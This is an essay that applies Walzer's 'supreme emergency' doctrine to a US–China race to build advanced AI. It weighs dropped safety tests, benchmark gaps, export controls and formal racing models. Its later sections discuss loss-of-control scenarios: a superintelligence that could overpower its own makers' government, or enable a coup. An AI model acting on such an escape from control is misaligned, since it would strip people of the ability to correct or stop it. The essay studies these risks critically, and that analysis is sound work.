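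A government has more authority to endanger its own citizens than to endanger foreigners, but that authority has limits. Walzer considers leaders who defend a besieged city against the wishes of its residents. He holds them responsible when residents starve, even though they don't intend the deaths and ration food to save as many people as possible. Only the residents' consent would clear them. American voters have some say, through Congress, in the risks of an American AI program, while people in Kenya or Peru have none.

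### Pre-emption and prevention

A pre-emptive war is a first strike against an enemy who is about to attack, while a preventive war is an attack on a state that may become dangerous later. In 1842 the American secretary of state Daniel Webster allowed pre-emption only when the need for self-defence left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Walzer thinks this is too strict, because states often have days or weeks to decide. He would allow a first strike when an enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing to inflict it, and will become much more dangerous if the victim waits.

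Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president had announced that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not plan to start the fighting, but he still considers the Israeli strike legitimate.

He contrasts this with the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1702 England and its allies declared war on France, largely because Louis XIV's grandson had inherited the Spanish throne, which might one day have united the two kingdoms. The jurist Emer de Vattel, who defended preventive wars of this kind, later admitted that the allies had been too suspicious. Walzer holds that neither a neighbour's growing power nor the usual preparations of an arms race justify an attack, unless those preparations break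 a limit the states have accepted.

A rival's AI program usually resembles the Spanish inheritance more than the Egyptian army in the Sinai. It adds to the rival's power, but most of what it produces has peaceful uses, and it rarely shows what the rival intends. So under these criteria it would not justify bombing the rival's data centres.

Racing, however, is not an attack on the rival. Walzer allows a threatened state to arm itself and wait, so a government needs no special permission to fund laboratories or buy chips, but it does have to justify the danger it creates for everyone else. His 2006 preface offers some support for milder preventive measures. He opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive war but defended the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that came before it. He argues that measures short of war are easier to justify because they lack war's "unpredictable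 and often catastrophic consequences". An advocate of racing could make the same argument for relaxed safety rules, but only after showing that their consequences will stay small.

### Nuclear deterrence as a permanent emergency

Walzer himself extended supreme emergency to peacetime in his chapter on nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities. He considers the threat immoral even if nobody carries it out. He compares it to a state's threat to kill every murderer's family and friends in order to discourage murder. That state's officials might hate the policy and never have to use it, but they would still be ready to kill innocent people.

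He accepts deterrence anyway, for the time being. A country that obeys the rules in an ordinary war can usually make up for the disadvantage, but a country without nuclear weapons has no defence against an enemy willing to use them. Since 1945, he writes, "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". His argument requires only that surrender would cost a country values central to its independence, even if the enemy is not as evil as the Nazis. That is a lower standard than he set for the bombing of German cities.

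Nuclear deterrence is the best precedent for applying the supreme emergency doctrine to AI. It is a peacetime policy, its measures are preparatory, and the danger comes from a technology as well as from a particular enemy. If a rival with superintelligence could overpower everyone else, other countries might be as helpless against it as a non-nuclear country is against a nuclear power.

But deterrence is a better argument for keeping up with a rival than for beating one, because it works by leaving each side able to retaliate, whereas the purpose of an all-out race is often a decisive advantage. Walzer also stresses that deterrence had so far been "a bloodless strategy". The people it threatens live normal lives. Although deterrence carries a risk of accidental war, it succeeds only if nobody carries out the threat, whereas a race to build AI can't succeed unless somebody builds and uses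 the dangerous system.

The obvious objection is that a permanent emergency is not an exception. In 1940 time seemed to be running out, but people have lived with the possibility of a nuclear attack on any day for more than eighty years. If a danger can count as imminent for that long, requiring imminence does little to limit the doctrine. Walzer makes nearly the same point about soldiers who plead that combat is always extreme. He says the laws of war already allow for its ordinary extremities, and nobody can adjust them further "if we are to have any rules at all". A danger that lasts for generations likewise calls for rules designed for it, which legislatures can debate and amend.

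Epidemics are the familiar example of a peacetime emergency. *Return to Status Quo Ante*, an article on pandemic powers, argues that a government may do what is practical to end the emergency but must then restore normal politics, because only normal politics can produce legitimate decisions. A quarantine can meet that condition because outbreaks end and the quarantine can then be lifted.

Walzer partly anticipates the objection. He calls deterrence a bad way of coping, says that supreme emergency "is never a stable position", and holds that states must look for another route to peace, even at some risk. A government that used his argument for an AI race would therefore have to seriously seek an agreement with its rival and accept some chance of losing ground in the attempt. He sets no deadline, and nuclear powers still rely on deterrence almost half a century after he wrote. But he does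 require states to look for a way out, and the Department of War's memorandum includes no such duty. It says military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins".

### Could a lesser danger justify a lesser wrong?

Advocates of racing can reply that they don't need a danger as great as the one Britain faced. Walzer set his threshold so high because he was asking when leaders may deliberately kill civilians. Skipping a safety test breaks a regulation or a promise but usually hurts nobody, so they can argue that a smaller or less certain danger would justify it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore call this kind of view "sliding scale threshold deontology". The worse it is to break a rule, the greater the disaster must be before anyone may break it. Most people already think this way.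 An ambulance driver may go through a red light to save a patient but may not run over a pedestrian.

Walzer also uses the term "sliding scale", but for a different idea, which he rejects: that the same rule gets weaker as one side's cause becomes more just, or as its defeat becomes more terrible. He summarises this as "the more justice, the more right". He finds a hint of it in Rawls, who wrote that acts permissible in legitimate self-defence may be ruled out in a more doubtful war, though he doubts that Rawls meant to go as far as others might. His main objection, which he also made to Churchill's plan for Norway, is that the victims have done nothing to lose their rights. The scale also lets soldiers erode the rules little by little, and soldiers who wrongly believe that their cause is just will use it as readily as those who are right.

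Michael Walzer prefers a rule that leaders keep until disaster is imminent and only then break: "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". Leaders who do this at least know they have broken the rule, while officials who grant a series of small waivers may never notice that they have abandoned it.

So the argument about lesser wrongs withstands his criticism if it compares different rules, but it fails if advocates repeatedly use the size of the stakes to weaken the same safety rule. The Department of War's memorandum makes this easy. It created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and no single waiver has to look like an emergency decision.

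Another, more direct reply is that imposing a small risk of killing everyone is not a lesser wrong. Suppose that cancelling a test raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 800,000 deaths, more than the half a million civilians Walzer says Allied terror bombing killed in Germany and Japan. A real test may not matter that much, and if racing reduces some other danger, that should count in its favour. The average is also a crude measure, because by far the most likely result is that nobody dies. But anyone who wants a lower threshold still has to show that the added risk is tiny, and the cancelled test might have been the best way to find out.

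### Intended harm and imposed risk

Intention is still an important difference. The raids on German cities would have failed if they had hurt and frightened nobody, whereas the developers of an untested AI system will be glad if it hurts nobody. Under the principle of double effect, the developers' position is therefore much better than the British air staff's.

Walzer thinks the principle is too lenient. He argues that soldiers who have no wish to kill civilians must still try to reduce the harm they can foresee, even at some risk to themselves. His example comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who was clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Richards shouted a warning first, although any Germans inside might have come out firing. At one cellar, he and another man shouted twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the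 pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer.

The ordinary principle would have allowed Richards to throw the bomb without shouting. Walzer thinks a decent soldier owed the warning to the people who might be inside. A safety test has much the same function. It takes time and may give a competitor an advantage, but it can reveal a danger while there is still a chance to stop.

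Walzer says the amount of care required depends on the target, the urgency and the available technology. One of his examples helps the advocates of speed. A gas company working under a street must normally follow very strict safety standards, but if it has to work quickly to prevent an explosion on the next street, it may relax them without violating the residents' rights. It does not need a supreme emergency to justify this. However, the company knows what the danger is and where it is, and it relaxes its standards without abandoning them.

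During the Second World War, Allied officials applied a demanding version of due care even to the threat of a German atomic bomb. They wanted to stop a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, from making heavy water for German research. They sent commandos because an air raid was more likely to kill civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died, but a second group succeeded without casualties. American aircraft bombed the plant, killing 22 Norwegian civilians, only after the Germans had resumed production and tightened security.

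In an AI race, precautions mostly cause delay, and advocates can fairly say that the delay affects the whole country, not just a few volunteers. Walzer does not ask soldiers to take precautions that would almost certainly doom their mission. By that standard, a government might refuse a two-year test, but it would need a much better reason to refuse a two-week one.

Good intentions also count for less as the possible harm grows. Walzer considered proposals for a limited nuclear war, in which each side would aim only at military targets. He objected that the people killed unintentionally might include most of those the war was supposed to protect, so no military aim could justify their deaths. The same objection applies to a government that risks human extinction to protect its own population.

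### Secrecy, waived regulation and dropped tests

Secrecy is the easiest of the three measures to defend. Governments keep military secrets in peacetime without claiming an emergency, and the Department of War's memorandum has a classified annex. Hiding a model's weights from thieves may make everyone safer. Hiding test failures or accidents from the public is harder to defend, because citizens cannot consent to risks they don't know about. Walzer admires Finland's decision to resist the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because the Finnish people knew what the Soviets had demanded. He contrasts Finland with ancient Melos, whose rulers would not let the Athenians present their demands to the people. Secrecy about dangers also keeps outside experts from finding mistakes, as it did with the wartime calculations about igniting the atmosphere.

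The case for waiving regulations depends on which regulations are waived. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on hiring, contracting and data sharing. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling such barriers "operational risks" and saying the department was "blowing up these barriers". If a hiring rule slows the work for no good reason, the department can abolish it. If the rule is useful, a moderate danger could justify suspending it, since officials can restore it later with little lasting damage. The memorandum also leaves laws passed by Congress in force, so it is much more limited than a claim of supreme emergency.

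But the same list includes "test and evaluation and certification", and the argument is much weaker for those. The Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days of public release. Its memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In context, "alignment" might mean agreement among government offices, not AI systems that do what people intend. On either reading, the memorandum gives no evidence for the comparison. It also does not explain why the department could not keep the same standards and use more staff and equipment to test models faster.

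The government later moved partway back towards testing. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 6 June still told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also required rigorous "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to protect American troops. If agencies can do both, dropping tests was probably never necessary for speed.

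Most military uses of AI can cause only limited harm, so a commander under attack might reasonably use a partly tested program to plan supplies. But if people may be unable to correct or stop a system, its failure could leave nobody able to restore the missing safeguards. Skipping the tests for such a system would need at least as strong a case as Walzer demands for a supreme emergency, including good evidence that testing would forfeit the last chance to avert a catastrophe.

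## Would a rival's lead in advanced AI be a supreme emergency?

American advocates of racing usually see a Chinese lead in advanced AI as the catastrophe to avoid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that such a lead would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

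Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, replies that the argument for this danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". He accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, and that it needs good drones and cyber defences. But he objects that advocates skip steps when they observe that China is authoritarian and might take the lead, and then conclude that it could dominate the world. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing or everyday use of AI, and one country need not lead in all of them. Bauschard asks whether the supposed advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will survive the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a better model does not provide by itself.

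He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as a tool that the Chinese state controls. That is slightly unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the same risks and that domination would follow if they avoided them. The complaint about missing steps is much stronger, and anyone who claims an emergency has to answer it.

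### How might a lead become domination?

The most frightening possibility is that AI could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also considers a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. A country might gain either capability through self-accelerating research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. The leading country's progress would then speed up, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it.

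The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that for this to happen, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The target country could add decoys to make the strike harder. A perfect missile defence would have to stop missiles that change course at random, and it still would not stop a bomb that arrives some other way. Fearon points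 out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out. To protect against cyberattack, a government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

Fearon's best evidence is North Korea. The United States has a far larger economy and thousands more nuclear warheads, but it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers, he writes, is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can hold out if it cares more about the outcome.

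Rendall and colleagues answer that Fearon dismisses superintelligence partly because nobody can define it, and that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about superintelligence's military limits to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to be less confident than Fearon, but most of his argument doesn't depend on defining superintelligence. However clever the attacker is, its hardware has to work the first time, and the defender can still add decoys.

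Fearon also argues that if superintelligence could do whatever physics allows, nobody could safely trust any government with such powers, including their own. He thinks the rational policy would then be to stop the work everywhere rather than race to acquire them first.

His argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. He accepts that better targeting might help China attack Taiwan, and he does not know whether one side could use AI to cripple the other's military communications while keeping its own secure. Conquest could end Taiwan's self-government. On Rawls's grounds, a threat to democracies in general might count as a supreme emergency even if the United States itself were safe.

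Even a decisive advantage does not automatically satisfy Walzer's condition of gravity. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers what China would expect from an American monopoly on superintelligence. It counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has fallen or if China is no longer a great power. But a country can lose great-power status without its people being enslaved, as Britain did in the twentieth century. To show a supreme emergency, an advocate has to explain both how the winner would gain its power and what it would do with that power.

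### How quickly do new technologies change the balance of power?

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, gives an economic reason for doubt in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity make a country powerful mainly by spreading through its whole economy, which takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers. The country that makes the most impressive inventions may therefore not benefit most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading industrial power, largely because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model will have very little effect on which country becomes more powerful.

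Fearon makes a similar point about armies. An AI system might invent a brilliant way to use drone swarms, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of design decisions and train units to use the drones.

The historical pattern may not hold for AI that can do engineering itself. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that, if nobody agrees to slow down, AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Ding's cases also concern whole economies, whereas a state can do great harm by mastering just one dangerous application.

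Cyberattack is the best example and the best answer to Bauschard. It needs no new factories, and governments can measure who is ahead. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

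If the positions were reversed, China would have a tool for breaking into American systems, and American defenders would have nothing to match it. This is the kind of specific difference in what one side can do to the other that Bauschard asks for. Advocates can add that full proof of the danger might come too late, especially if AI research accelerates itself, and Walzer's wager did not require certainty either.

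This answer shows that a Chinese lead could do serious harm and that the United States has good reasons to stay near the front. But stolen secrets and damaged power stations fall far short of the massacre or enslavement of a people. Walzer accepted a wager because Nazi rule had already shown what defeat would mean, and nobody has comparable evidence about a Chinese lead in AI.

### How far behind is China?

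China is currently behind, but estimates of the gap vary widely. In the spring, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. It estimated the models' ability and the difficulty of the test questions together. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which used unpublished questions. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 32 per cent against 71 on a hacking test.

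The gap then seemed to disappear. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40 per cent less, although Anthropic had already released a stronger model. The government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability came out about a week after its release. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record.

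By early December the United States was well ahead again on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The top American model scored 65, while the best Chinese model scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The commentator 祁 (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先* that the company revised the index in late October, adding harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth on the old version fell sharply on the new one.

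The revision does not explain everything. The Chinese technology article *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that in little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind. He blamed export controls, China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

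Within eight months, observers estimated that China was eight months behind, then level, then perhaps nine months behind. As with the missile gap, the most alarming estimate was not the most reliable. A government that suspended its safety rules in July because of Kimi K3 would have seen the gap reopen by December.

Computing power is a steadier measure. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. Bauschard notes that counts of data centres vary with the definition, but that available estimates show the United States with more than ten times as many as China.

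### Does AI research now speed itself up?

The American companies also have the clearest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that OpenAI's AI agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 days' work per researcher each day, up from half a day. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, which is not quite the same as how much faster they make discoveries.

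Self-acceleration would make a lead of any given length more valuable. Suppose AI capability, on some useful measure, doubles every eight months. A country eight months ahead then has twice its rival's capability. If self-acceleration shortens the doubling time to two months, the same lead means sixteen times the capability. This assumes that both countries speed up equally. If only the leader does, the gap grows even faster.

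For now, self-improvement helps the United States, and 祁 suspects it is one reason American models have pulled ahead. It makes a sudden Chinese lead less likely, but it would also make such a lead harder to reverse. Germany was already winning when Walzer thinks Britain's emergency began, whereas the American argument depends on China overtaking the United States, which has not happened.

Evidence that the window was closing would include Chinese models beating American ones on unpublished tests for several releases in a row, especially tests of hacking and AI research. Other signs would be China gathering its best chips into a single project, or its leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish, which Belfield suggests watching for. The most important evidence about imminence, more so than benchmark scores, would be whether American submarines can still hide and American military networks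 can still resist attack.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) trace how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of them summarises the research in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across the economy and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The state planning commission compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need.

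The history of this claim also gives reason to doubt it. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

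Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though they have much less money than their American competitors. In its new Five-Year Plan, China says it will "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious wording but goes further than the AI+ Initiative. *The three main doctrines* also cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns. That could be an early sign of a secret program or an ordinary precaution against arrest and recruitment.

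China's restraint might also depend on its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, with fewer chips and less capital, to bet everything on ever more computing power. If that is the main reason for their restraint, they might change course once they had enough chips. China could also have a secret project that its public plans don't reveal, and Rendall and colleagues say only that it does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

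There is still much better evidence that China wants useful AI and national strength than that it is sprinting towards superintelligence. Even a government that wanted superintelligence might not plan to destroy or enslave anyone. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which calls for decisive American superiority, warns of surrendering the future of technology "to a brutal authoritarian regime". The concerns it raises about surveillance, censorship and genetic engineering are serious, but they are mostly about China's influence over how other countries use technology.

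### Could something safer than racing work?

Export controls already slow China without loosening any American safety test. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that they raised the cost and uncertainty of Chinese AI development. Chinese companies adapted, and DeepSeek trained well-known models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that smuggling is reportedly widespread and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The controls may also be dangerous. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait.

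Export controls can delay China by months even if they are partly evaded, but the United States has not tightened its controls as far as it could. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access in November 2026. But the administration has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. That may be good trade policy, but a government that believed a Chinese lead threatened the country's survival would be very unlikely to let China buy the chips it needs to take the lead.

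Security against theft is easier to justify, because it preserves a lead with little provocation. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, thinks the two countries might even agree on a minimum level of security for their most capable projects. Each would probably keep spying on the other, but neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the technology. Strict security would slow researchers somewhat, and it would not prevent China from making advances of its own.

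Defensive preparation addresses the danger most directly. Fearon recommends backup communications, better isolation of command systems and weapons that are hard to find. These measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, because they would also help against a rival's ordinary spies and missiles. But defenders may need AI nearly as good as the attacker's to find flaws before the attacker does, which gives them a reason to keep up with the best models. They also have a reason to test those models, because they have to know whether a system works before relying on it.

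Agreement is the least certain alternative. Brundage thinks states could monitor the most advanced projects because they depend on large, visible data centres and a concentrated supply of chips. But inspectors would also need to know what the computers are doing and who controls them. He suggests hardware that can confirm some facts about a model without revealing its secrets, and accounts of how a country uses its computing power, to reduce the share left unexplained. Past agreements of this kind took years to negotiate and verify. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI but argues for moving rapidly towards one. CNAS rates the prospects of cooperation as poor and says that even near-equality with an uncooperative China would be dangerous.

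By Walzer's standard, an alternative needs only a reasonable chance of working, and a government can combine several. Chip controls, good security and stronger defences together seem likely to do more about a Chinese lead than skipping tests would, and none of them requires the United States to stop building advanced AI.

### Three cases

The table applies the test to three situations in which China is ahead or about to pull ahead. "Prospect of success" means the chance that dropping safety constraints to race would avert the danger.

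| Condition | A lead of some months | A lead of years | Verified proof of an approaching decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Not met | Possible but unproven | Met if the rival would use its power to destroy or enslave |
| Imminence | Not met | Not met by the lead alone | Met |
| Necessity | Not met | Doubtful | Met only if defence and negotiation would fail |
| Prospect of success | Fair | Poor | Good only if the two are almost level |

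A Chinese lead of some months would reverse the situation for much of 2026, when the United States was months ahead on most measures but its lead did not enable it to disarm China or dictate terms to it. A lead of the same length might matter more once AI accelerates AI research, but an advocate would need evidence that the lead had begun to translate into military power. Until then, the United States would have time to catch up by ordinary means.

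A lead of years would be much more serious. It could endanger Taiwan and other countries without nuclear weapons, and it might leave the United States permanently weaker. But if the lead is only a forecast, there is time to strengthen defences and controls, and if it already exists, skipping a few weeks of tests will not close it. Walzer's lower standard for nuclear deterrence might support a large effort to catch up over many years if the alternative were helplessness, but an effort that long could include safety tests from the beginning.

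The third case could be a supreme emergency, but the evidence would have to be better than it was for the missile gap. Agencies with nothing to gain from a bigger budget would need to agree, using independent sources, that the rival's system could defeat real defences and would soon be ready. They would also need good evidence of what the rival's leaders intended to do with it.

Even then, racing might be the wrong response. A country far behind would do better to protect its nuclear forces, call on its allies, offer terms or try to sabotage the project, although sabotage could start a war. Racing could help only if the country were so close behind that a few weeks of testing would decide which side finished first. The argument for skipping the tests is strongest in that case, provided that the untested system would stay under its makers' control.

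## Does racing make an AI catastrophe more likely?

An untested AI system can protect a country from a rival only while people control the system. Advocates of racing tend to treat loss of control as a technical problem that researchers can solve during the race. Their critics reply that racing makes the problem harder to solve, so a government racing to avert one catastrophe may cause another.

### The Manhattan trap

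Critics can argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely while accepting everything the advocates say about superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous if both assumptions are true, and that nobody has much reason to race if either is false.

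Katzke and Futerman first argue that racing could lead to war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China's nuclear forces, China would have as much to fear from the American project as Americans have to fear from a Chinese one. Its leaders might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that a limited attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. They see three ways the United States could avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but the buildings and electricity it would need would make that very difficult. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

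Good security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, China keeps pace with little effort. If security stops them, China has a stronger reason to attack.

The next danger is that people lose control of the AI. A system that could overpower every other country's armed forces could presumably overpower those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if AI can give a country a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid improvement. Researchers would then have very little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

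Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could destroy what the race was meant to protect. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as China, which would make a coup much easier. Because a racing project is hurried and secret, Congress and the courts would have little chance to prepare limits on its power.

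The argument about control is the most convincing of these. A system strong enough to disarm China would probably also be strong enough to threaten Washington if it stopped following instructions. An advocate of racing could answer that the decisive weapon might be narrower, such as a program that only locates submarines. But that program would not be superintelligence, so the advocate would be giving up the case for racing to build superintelligence.

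The argument that a race could lead to war is less certain. Rendall and colleagues share this fear, but they point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from "ostensibly harmless activity", unless the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. This does little to support the case for racing, because a Chinese government that thought superintelligence was science fiction would not be racing to build it.

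### A model of competitors cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how much competition reduces safety.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

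The maximum *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If it is large, one team is usually well ahead and the others gain little by skipping precautions. If it is close to zero, the teams are almost equal and none takes any precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

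The result depends on what the *n* teams know. In each case below, a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.
- If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

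The last formula holds because the second team can overtake the leader by cutting its own precautions by more than the gap between them. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its precautions until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the second team. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept any danger short of certain disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then keep a safety level of only 0.2, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

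Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If neither knows either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends on the size of the leader's lead over the other team. That lead is at least 1 a quarter of the time, and the leader then chooses complete safety. The risk averages about 56 per cent in the other cases, so the overall risk is 42 per cent.

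The formulas give these risks of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases. Elsewhere in the model, they reduce the risk when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Emergency rhetoric can also increase the risk by raising enmity. Officials who persuade their country that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction in effect raise enmity to 1. With two fully informed teams, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the risk.

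The effect of information is more surprising, because the risk in every row is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, whereas a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut them. Information is dangerous mainly when it reveals a close race, so this result is compatible with the lesson of the missile gap, that governments should find out what a rival is doing before they race. In that case better information revealed a large American lead, and in the model a team that knows it has a large lead can take every precaution and still win.

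The model's percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume, rather than show, that cutting precautions increases both speed and danger. They also assume that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, but real developers may not know how to make superintelligence safe at any speed. The teams in the model choose only once, and they can't learn from accidents, steal from each other, attack each other or make agreements.

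Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some people may hold that view. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that similar thinking could lead officials in an AI race to accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control.

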